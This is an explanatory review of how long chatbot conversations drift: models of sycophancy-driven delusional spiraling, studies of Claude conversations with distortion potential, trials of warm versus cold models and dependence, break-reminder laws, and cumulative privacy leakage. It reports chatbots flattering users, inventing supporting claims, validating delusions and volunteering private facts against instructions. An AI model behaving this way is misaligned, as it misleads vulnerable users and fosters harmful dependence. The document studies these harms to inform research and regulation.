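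Averaging the model's vectors for phrases such as "The Earth is round" gives a vector B for desirable content, and doing the same for phrases such as "The Earth is flat" gives a vector D for undesirable content. The pieces of the conversation so far have vectors P₁, P₂ and so on. The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point in similar directions. In Johnson and Huo's simplified account of the model's attention mechanism, the next piece of content is desirable if B has a larger dot product than D with a weighted average of the conversation's vectors, and undesirable if D has the larger one.

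If that average favours D, undesirable content comes at once. If it favours B, desirable content comes first and joins the conversation. It may seem that this would keep the model on course. But if B·D is greater than B·B, which can happen when D is the longer vector, every desirable piece moves the average in a direction that favours D a little more. The output then tips after n* desirable pieces, where

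n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

and one rounds the result up. T is a scaling constant. The top of the fraction is the head start that the conversation gives to desirable content, and the bottom is the rate at which each new desirable piece uses it up.

Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula in two dimensions, with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a question A = (0.4, −0.3). Suppose the conversation consists of A, two pieces of other content C, and A again. With T = 1 and C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula gives n* = 1. Changing only the earlier content, to C = (−0.2, −0.2), gives n* = 4, even though the final question is the same.

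The evidence for the formula is limited. In six small models, it correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) extended the test to seven models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases. They compared this result with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always guessing "immediate" if most cases are immediate. The prompts were single questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", and the models were not trained as chat assistants, so the test concerns tipping within one reply more than drift over forty replies.

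The vector measure also has trouble with negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", and the model represents the two with similar vectors. The measure disagreed with a reading of whole sentences twice, both times on negated sentences. An assistant has to mention a user's delusion to argue against it, so a warning system based on this measure might flag those replies by mistake.

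Johnson and Huo also tested a broader prediction on 207,443 chatbot messages from the logs that Moore and colleagues collected. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor of whether the next reply would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and the length of the conversation had almost no effect, at 1.04. This fits the idea that each concession makes another more likely. But the same association would appear if some conversations were worse than others throughout, so Johnson and Huo's view that it rules out the persistence of some topics as an explanation seems too strong. The logs are also an unusual sample, because Moore and colleagues excluded any that did not appear to show delusions.

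### How the user and the model move each other

A model's behaviour can drift even when its user doesn't change, as in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, where the simulated user wanted the same thing throughout. A user's beliefs can also drift while the model keeps following the same rule, because the beliefs affect the user's messages, which affect the model's replies, which in turn affect the beliefs.

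Whether such a loop runs away depends on its strength. Suppose a 1-point rise in a user's confidence leads, through the assistant's next reply, to a further rise of half a point, then a quarter, and so on. The total rise approaches 2 points. If each rise is instead nine-tenths of the one before, the total approaches 10 points. If each rise is at least as large as the one before, confidence keeps growing until it reaches the top of the scale.

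Yildirim (2026), in *Researchers Identify 3 Key Drivers Behind 'AI Psychosis'*, describes a psychiatric hypothesis of this kind. After looking for patterns in published and reported cases, researchers in the UK and Germany proposed an "amplification spiral" that begins when the chatbot matches the user's way of speaking and continues without the reality checks that friends or professionals might provide. Case reports can suggest such a mechanism, but they cannot show how often the same conditions occur without leading to psychosis.

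The mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* makes the loop explicit. A user wants to know which of two answers is true and starts at 50% confidence in each. In every round:

1. She voices one of the answers, choosing it with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
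3. It reports one. An impartial reply picks at random. A sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so one round can't move her belief by much more than 10 percentage points. But if she starts at 50% and gets twelve more reports for one side than for the other, her belief in that side rises to over 99%. As she becomes more confident in an answer, she voices it more often, and so the chatbot confirms it more often.

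The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became 99% confident of the false answer than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became that confident. The researchers also tried replacing the sycophantic replies with randomly invented claims that ignored the user's opinion, and these misled fewer users. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because it separates the effect of the feedback loop between user and chatbot from the effect of hearing falsehoods.

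Warning the user helped but didn't solve the problem. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, still came to believe the false answer more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels the sycophancy became easier to notice, and the danger declined.

The user in these simulations reasons better than any real person, so real people might do worse. But her only source of information about the question is the chatbot, whereas a sceptical friend or a library book might help real people do better.

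*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the same process as a landscape with two stable states, one of them delusional. The barrier between the states depends on the user's biases and liking for flattery, and on the assistant's sycophancy. Outside evidence can move the user back over the barrier if it is strong and authentic enough. Mild correction may accomplish very little in this model, whereas in the Bayesian one every piece of honest counter-evidence shifts the odds by the same amount, so steady mild correction works in the end. Choosing between the models would require measuring what people believe during such conversations.

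### Drift in ordinary conversations

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is the best evidence of how often any of this happens, which simulations and logs from people who came to harm cannot show. It uses a fixed written standard to grade three kinds of potential harm. Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, and action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values.

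Each is rated none, mild, moderate or severe. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user who suspects they have a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The reality distortion potential is none if Claude notes that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and severe if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" by comparing the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could therefore distort the patient's choices, but whether this happens depends on what the patient wants and what the doctor does.

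The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 graded these and briefly described what happened in the more serious ones. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

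To check the grades, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for conditions, such as the user's vulnerability, that might make distortion more likely. Opus matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of those that the full grading rated moderate or severe on any scale.

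Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe value judgement distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion potential in about 1 in 6,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

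These figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly graded 0.7% of the screened conversations as severe, about two-thirds of these would be errors. Fifty labelled conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the results as precise.

They found that conversations with reality distortion potential mostly escalated. Users brought a suspicion or a theory, Claude validated it, and they built a larger one on top of it. Claude rarely fabricated anything outright. Conversations with value judgement or action distortion potential mostly stayed level, although a substantial number of the action cases also escalated. This makes intuitive sense, because a user can always add more people to a conspiracy theory, while someone who asks "what should I text him?" tends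 to come back with the same question about the next text.

But Opus read summaries of grouped conversations and recorded whether each summary described escalation, and nobody plotted a score turn by turn. For reality distortion, 132 summaries covered 7,200 conversations, and the researchers noticed during development that summaries did not always match the underlying chats. The finding suggests where to look for drift, but it is too indirect to show how fast drift happens.

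Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single conversations. A user who starts a new chat about his theory every morning might contribute twenty level conversations, each beginning a little further from reality than the last. The "mostly level" finding therefore applies only within a chat and doesn't show whether a user's beliefs drift over a month. Anthropic acknowledges that its current safeguards are similarly limited because they work mainly on individual exchanges. It also argues that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because many users ask for verdicts and scripts and accept them with little resistance.

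### Learning, persuasion and drift

If drift is measured as change from the first turn, the student who gives up the belief that heavier objects fall faster has drifted, and so has the man with the gravity theory. A judge who knows the right answer can tell these cases apart by accuracy, but accuracy is little help when someone becomes a vegetarian after a long discussion of farming. Under the definition that Sharma and colleagues use, the question is then whether the new judgement fits the person's own deeper values, and she may not know that herself for some time.

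Judging a conversation by the accuracy of the user's beliefs also gives too much credit for lucky outcomes. In the Bayesian simulations, the same sycophantic chatbot led some users to near-certainty about the truth and others to near-certainty about the falsehood, depending largely on which opinion they happened to voice early on. Those who reached the truth would have believed the falsehood just as firmly after a different start. A good tutor presents evidence that depends on the subject rather than on what the student would like to hear.

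A transcript can be poor evidence of this difference. Suppose the chatbot in the simulations is sycophantic but never invents anything, and a user keeps voicing the false answer. Each of the two available facts has a 40% chance of supporting her, so the chatbot has a supporting fact to report with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If her answer were true and the chatbot impartial, it would confirm her 60% of the time. A sycophant misleading a mistaken user and an impartial chatbot informing a correct one therefore produce almost the same transcript. Telling 64% from 60%, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take roughly 1,600 replies. The strongest evidence is the fact the chatbot saw but left out, which never appears in the conversation.

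Someone who knows the subject can often spot what is missing. Someone with access to the model can also put the same question to fresh copies, some from a user who voices the false answer and some from a user who voices the true one. An impartial chatbot would report a fact in favour of the false answer 40% of the time to both users, while the sycophant would do so 64% of the time to the first and 16% to the second. About 20 replies to each user would usually be enough to reveal the sycophant. Outside the simulation, a tester who finds that the answers differ still has to judge whether the difference leaves either user misinformed, since a good doctor also tells a nervous patient and a reckless one different things about a drug.

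## Dependence on the system

A user who asks the assistant what to do before every decision may have come to need it in a way that harms her or takes the place of other support. This can happen without any drift, while her beliefs remain accurate and the assistant's advice remains as sensible as it was months earlier. Whether it has happened depends mostly on her life outside the chat, which the chat includes only when she mentions it.

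### Use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Use is how much time someone spends with a system or how many messages they send. Reliance means counting on the system for something, such as directions or comfort. Attachment is an emotional bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as forming when someone perceives a partner as safe and reliable. Dependence also involves harm or displacement. A translator who uses a chatbot eight hours a day and relies on it for her income, without any bond, is not dependent for that reason alone, and neither is a widower who is fond of a chatbot he talks to only on Sundays.

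Research on decision aids has a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether the user accepted the system's answer when it was wrong. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that emotional support has no equivalent test, because someone would have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. They define emotional overreliance by its character instead of its amount, as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. They treat harm as a separate question.

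### Three definitions of dependence

Under one definition, a person is dependent on the system if losing it would upset them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measure emotional dependence roughly this way, with questions about distress at separation and about needing the chatbot. This is easy to ask about, but people also grieve for things that were good for them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems, which a bereaved person might report too. The distress may also stay hidden while the system is available, and the transcript doesn't cover what happens after the person loses access.

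Another definition comes from research on addiction, which separates liking (the pleasure an experience gives) from wanting (the drive to seek it out). The two usually rise and fall together, but in dependence wanting stays strong while liking fades. A user might open the app every night although the conversations have begun to bore him. This definition leaves out someone who enjoys the chatbot more every month and has stopped seeing her friends. It also includes mild habits that harm nobody.

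The definition of dependence closest to the worry is that a person keeps relying on the system and is worse off than she would be without it. Let Y₁ be how well she is doing after six months with the chatbot, and Y₀ how well she would be doing after the same six months without it. She is worse off if Y₁ < Y₀. The definition also requires continued reliance because one piece of bad advice could make her worse off without making her dependent. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so even a long and candid transcript of her six months with the chatbot cannot show how she would have done without it.

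A randomised trial avoids this problem for groups by comparing people who were given the system with similar people who were not. It estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, but even an excellent trial can't show the effect on one user. An average of zero, for example, could mean that the chatbot affected nobody or that it helped as many people as it hurt.

Transcripts can contain signs that a user is more or less likely to be dependent on the chatbot. She may say that she no longer talks to anyone else, apologise to the chatbot for staying away, or hand over one decision after another, which is the kind of reliance that Sharma and colleagues graded. Timestamps also show how often she returns and at what hours. Studies that also measure how users are doing are needed to establish how well any of these signs indicates dependence.

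### A month with warmer and colder versions of one model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download, by adding different multiples of a list of numbers to its internal activity. Adding the full list (a dose of +1) made the model joke, talk about its feelings and show interest in a friendship. Subtracting it (−1) made the model formal and distant.

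In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or UK policy debates) and whether the model could use earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from participants tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by about 3 points over the month. The rest came from participants finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage. Kirk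 and colleagues conclude that ratings collected after one conversation, the kind usually used for training, overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week in every condition, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the study ending more than a steadily growing bond. Participants who had used the relationship-seeking versions also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

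A moderate dose of +0.5 had the strongest effects. At +1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compared the doses with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, not far below the dose with the strongest effects.

To supplement the questionnaires, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The odds of choosing to say goodbye were about twice those in the trial where people had a single conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this difference could have other causes. The choice also did not distinguish warm from cold models on average, because many people said goodbye to the coldest version too.

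Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they call a sign of dependency formation. About a quarter of participants would show this pattern if each trend rose or fell at random, independently of the other, so the difference between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. That is roughly 25% against 21%, so most of the people who showed it would probably have done so with a relationship-avoiding version too. When the relationship-seeking version was combined with personal conversation, the difference was one more person in every 11.

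The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but that benefit shrank over the month.

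The result of this experiment therefore depends on how dependence is defined. Warm models increased people's distress at separation and made them somewhat more likely to keep wanting the chatbot after their liking for it faded. On average, warm models did not leave people measurably worse off than cold models did. A month may be too short for harm to appear, and because the experiment compared two kinds of chatbot, it cannot show whether using either is better than using none.

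The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, while the difference between warm and cold models was 2.7 points. The personal group also ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a comparison that was not randomised, the personal group's emotional health was no worse than that of people who had only one conversation, while the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a lost opportunity more than direct harm. Giving the model access to earlier chats had almost no effect on any of these outcomes, though participants clearly noticed it.

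### Why the link with heavy use is correlational

In a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, and reported more problematic use, even after adjustment for their scores at the start.

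However, nobody assigned how long each participant used the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from about 1 to 28 minutes. More use might cause dependence, but people who are becoming dependent also use a chatbot more, and some other event could cause both. Suppose a man's relationship ends in the second week. He talks to the chatbot for longer, and at the end of the month he is lonelier and says he needs it. His starting scores were recorded before the break-up, so adjusting for them doesn't remove the problem. A trial that randomly assigned different daily limits could settle the matter.

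The associations may also be of little practical importance. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that with so many participants, even small changes in behaviour or experience can be statistically significant. Average loneliness fell slightly during the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

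Even the randomised comparison of voice with text is less secure than it looks. At equal daily time, voice users scored lower on dependence than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. But the voice groups averaged 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, and the text group averaged 4.4. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares typical voice users with text users who are keener than most, which may explain the voice users' lower scores.

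The same caution applies to the findings on conversation topics. At equal daily time, people assigned personal topics scored slightly lower on dependence than people who chose their own. Kirk and colleagues found higher reliance with personal topics, but they compared them with policy debates and used different questionnaires.

### Trials that compare chatbots with something else

Guingrich and Graziano enrolled 183 people, of whom 155 finished. For three weeks, half of them talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day, and the others played word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. The chatbot group wanted company and support more after one and two weeks, but not after three.

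Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the players had kept playing the games. This is good evidence that three weeks of daily use doesn't make most people dependent. It is weaker evidence about the few who continued. Six of the 65 were still using Replika when surveyed, and it is unclear whether any of them were dependent.

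The null result on loneliness is also weaker evidence than the one from Kirk and colleagues, because a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group is more likely than not to miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 people who used one of four commercial chatbots for social and emotional conversations for five weeks with 60 who carried on as usual. Attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points has a very wide confidence interval, from 2 to 64. Scores on a dependence questionnaire, however, showed no sign of a difference, rising by 9% in the first group and 10% in the second. About 15% of each group reported at least one symptom of dependence at the end.

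The withdrawal score on that questionnaire rose significantly among the active users, by 18%, but it also rose by 16% among the people who had carried on as usual, and the difference between the groups was far from significant. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the study was too small to exclude moderate effects in either direction. Individual reactions could still be strong. One participant, who felt that ChatGPT knew things about her that close friends did not, wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

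All four studies paid people to use a chatbot for a few minutes a day. People who seek out a chatbot companion and talk to it for hours may respond differently, and researchers cannot ethically assign vulnerable people to heavy use. They could ask existing heavy users to volunteer for a trial that randomly assigns half of them to stop for a month. This would come closer to measuring whether these people are worse off with the system, though the trial would have to run long enough for any distress at stopping to pass.

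### Looking for overreliance in transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use an AI companion, using conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated after the survey by Hwang and colleagues. After excluding pure role play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Annotators looked for 14 markers of emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm. They counted a harm only if the text linked it to the relationship with the AI, so a user's sadness about a divorce didn't count on its own.

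At least one marker appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and evidence of harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The first figure is not a rate of overreliance, because the most widespread marker, treating the AI as a genuine companion, was applied even to a user who asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. Heavy patterns were concentrated in a few relationships, with five transcripts containing 61% of all marked turns. The harms ranged from anger at an unhelpful reply to loss of confidence. One harm, "dependency", overlaps with the emotional dependence marker, so some of the association between markers and harms comes from the definitions.

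Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three freely available language models could find the markers. For 12 of the 14 markers, at least one set-up did well by their standard. No set-up ever detected the other two, compulsive return and no longer needing to talk to other people, which are arguably the markers closest to dependence. These two were also the rarest, with one and five examples, so the test is weak evidence about whether a detector could learn to find them. Compulsive return is also hard to see in any single conversation, and among users whose logs had usable dates, the median history covered only 0.1 days.

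Detection would be harder in practice, even for the successful detectors. Each test set contained one marked turn for every four unmarked ones, and real conversations contain far fewer marked turns. If a detector caught 90% of claims that the AI is uniquely able to meet the user's needs and wrongly flagged 2.5% of other turns, nine out of ten of its flags in the test would be correct. But annotators found only 16 such claims in 12,726 user turns. On that full collection, the same detector would catch about 14 claims and raise about 318 false alarms, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. The models' input could also include up to five turns after the one being classified, which would not be available to a monitor running during the conversation.

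A false alarm can do harm if it leads a system to discourage a relationship that is helping someone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on patterns that recur and combine, and starting with mild steps, such as asking a user what she thinks before giving an opinion. They argue that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic intervention. This approach seems right for the user who asks about every decision, because if she is only busy, answering a question about her own view takes her a few seconds.

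### Laws that use a clock

Legislators have mostly chosen requirements that are easier to check than dependence. Three sets of rules now in force require reminders after a fixed period of use.

| Place | Who gets the reminder | When | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | Suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human |
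| New York | All users | At the start (no more than once a day), then at least every three hours | State that the user is not communicating with a human |
| China | All users | After two hours of continuous use | Suggest a break |

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. SB 243 also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people sue if a violation injures them (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). New York requires a similar protocol. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains, but users cannot sue under the law. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) contains the wording on reminders.

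An inspector can verify a reminder from timestamps alone, but elapsed time is a poor proxy for dependence. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependency from conversations of five to ten minutes. Such use would not normally trigger a reminder set for two or three hours, and neither would thirty two-minute questions spread over a day. California's law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across many interactions, but it times reminders by the length of a single interaction.

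Time-based reminders do catch extreme sessions. Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, so a three-hour rule could have produced several reminders a day if it had covered him. The same rule would also interrupt a housebound person enjoying a long story game. Long hours are not a reliable sign of harm. Fang and colleagues cite research in which intensely involved online gamers had better psychological and social outcomes than lonely people who played more casually.

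Many attached users already know that the chatbot is not human, so they learn nothing from the statement that says so. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were a person, and that a reminder interrupts this. He may be right, but none of the trials above tested it. The reminder could even hurt some users by repeating what already makes them sad. One woman in the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied told her companion that she felt sad to be venting to an AI because it seemed she had no one else.

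Earlier versions of SB 243 addressed the causes of dependence more directly. According to analyses by the California Assembly and the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. An inspector could test for such behaviour, for example by looking for replies that plead with a user not to leave. The three-hour reminders would also have covered adults. The legislature dropped the requirement on rewards and use before passing the law, and SB 300, an amendment proposed in January 2026, did not restore it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes SB 300's changes, which concern minors and sexual content.

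Five Chinese government bodies issued rules on 10 April 2026 that explicitly address dependence, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation, they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuous emotional interaction. Article 8, according to Just Security, forbids "excessively catering to users" where this makes them emotionally dependent or addicted, or harms their relationships with other people. Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence. Xinhua (2026) adds that platforms must detect emotional distress and limit excessive use.

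This rule is much closer to the real concern than one based on time, but it is also much harder to enforce. A regulator has to show that catering caused the dependence, which no transcript can settle. The word "excessively" could also lead regulators to focus on the wrong models. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, while the warmest version put people off. A regulator who looked only for extreme behaviour might pass the versions that create the strongest bonds. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and proposes taking users' mental condition into account. That would target protection better, but providers would have to collect or infer sensitive information about their users' health.

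Better evidence on break reminders would be fairly easy to get. The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 cover crisis referrals and suicide protocols, so they won't show whether the reminders change anything. But the American laws set only a maximum interval between reminders, so an operator could randomly assign some users to a reminder every hour and others to one every three hours, then ask both groups a month later how often they see their friends.

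## Information disclosed piece by piece

People who talk to a chatbot about personal matters grow more comfortable telling it things. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information out of 100. After one week, those who discussed personal topics gave ratings 4 points higher than those who discussed politics, and after four weeks the difference was 9 points. These ratings don't measure what people revealed, but they are a reason to expect regular users to disclose more over time.

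Information can be disclosed piece by piece by a user to a system, or by a system to a user. A user might give her birth date, sex and occupation on different days, which together could reveal who she is. A system might release restricted information in parts that each look safe. In both cases, the harm depends on what an observer can infer by combining everything disclosed so far with what the observer already knew. The observer may be a company, a thief with stolen logs, or the user asking the questions.

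### From three facts to one person

The woman's three facts might identify her even in a city of a million people. Suppose residents' birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, half the residents are women, one person in 500 has her occupation, and the three facts are independent. Eighty years contain about 29,220 dates, so about 34 other residents share her birth date, and about 17 of them are women. Dividing by 500 gives an expected 0.03 other women with her occupation, so the chance that nobody else in the city fits is about 97%.

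Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure of leakage that works for this example, although they designed it for dangerous knowledge. If an observer gives the right answer a probability p beforehand and p′ after seeing everything released, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the answer has become. Multiplying by p′ makes a rise from 10% to 90% count for much more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold.

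| What the observer knows, besides the city | Expected other matches | Chance of picking her from the matches | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.003 |
| Birth date only | 34 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Birth date and sex | 17 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Birth date, sex and occupation | 0.03 | 98% | 13.6 |

Her occupation appears to cause nearly all the leakage only because she gave it last. On its own it leaks almost nothing. A rule that allowed any fact with a leakage below 0.5 would allow all three and still let the observer identify her.

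Real facts are rarely independent. If one in 100 women of her age has her occupation, instead of one in 500, the expected number of others rises to 0.17 and the chance that she is the only match falls to 84%. The observer also needs an outside source that connects the facts to a name, such as a staff page and a public birthday message. Such sources are common enough that early attempts to anonymise data failed. Glukhov and colleagues recount that data holders removed names and other identifiers, but unusual combinations of the remaining facts still identified people.

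### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from a released result. A system achieves it by adding randomness. The result has privacy level ε if changing one person's data makes no output more than e^ε times as likely.

Suppose a survey app asks people whether they have used illegal drugs. It sends the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has used drugs as from someone who hasn't, so one reply can change an observer's odds that the person has used drugs by at most a factor of three. The level ε is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 1.1.

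If the app answers the same question ten times with fresh randomness, the factors multiply and could reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while the levels add up to about 11. Under the composition rule, k releases at level ε have a combined level of at most k × ε. An operator can therefore set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering once it is reached, without predicting which combination of answers would be revealing.

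### When a refusal reveals the answer

Query auditing gives exact answers but refuses some questions. An auditing program records its answers and checks whether a new one, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret. For example, a personnel system might give the total salary of a team of five. If someone then asks for the total without Ana, the program refuses, because subtracting one total from the other would give Ana's salary.

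A refusal can reveal a secret if the decision to refuse depends on the true answer. Suppose a program has said that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla is £50,000, and someone asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If the answer is also £50,000, Carla's exact salary stays hidden and the program can answer. If it is lower, answering would reveal that Carla earns £50,000, so the program refuses. Anyone who understands this rule can work out Carla's salary from the refusal.

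The solution is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. The program refuses whenever at least one possible answer consistent with its earlier answers would reveal a secret. The questioner then learns nothing new from a refusal, but the program has to refuse many questions it could have answered safely.

Users can also reveal a fact by declining to discuss it. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated users who were instructed not to state personal facts. Those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, a model that guessed facts from the record was more likely to guess "not insured". This made its guesses more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones, so declining could expose a user's lack of insurance or cause an insured user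 to be wrongly labelled uninsured.

### Why free text has no price list

A privacy budget requires a known privacy loss for each release, and there is no agreed way to measure the loss from a sentence. The survey app's loss can be calculated from its probabilities, but a user who types "I start at six tomorrow" adds no randomness, and what she reveals depends on what else an observer knows or will learn later. Auditing has a related problem, because the program needs a list of secrets and a way to work out everything an answer implies, which is possible for a table of salaries but not for a conversation about someone's week.

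*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, and in another session mentions the code used to book it. Later, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. None of these records is sensitive when the assistant stores it, yet together they show where and when the user is going for counselling.

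Yang and colleagues tested how often an assistant would state such a connection unnecessarily. In 288 synthetic cases, they gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary task, such as writing a message about a changed payment date, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. When the model saw the complete history, it still stated the full connection in at least two of three attempts in 22.9% of cases. When it instead used one of six systems that store and retrieve selected memories, the figure was between 5.9% and 13.9%, depending on the system.

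Another test shows why checking facts one by one is not enough. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that linked records but left the sensitive service, place and date visible. When the model saw the complete history as separate items, disclosure fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. The same three facts were visible both times, so most of the disclosure depended on the links between them.

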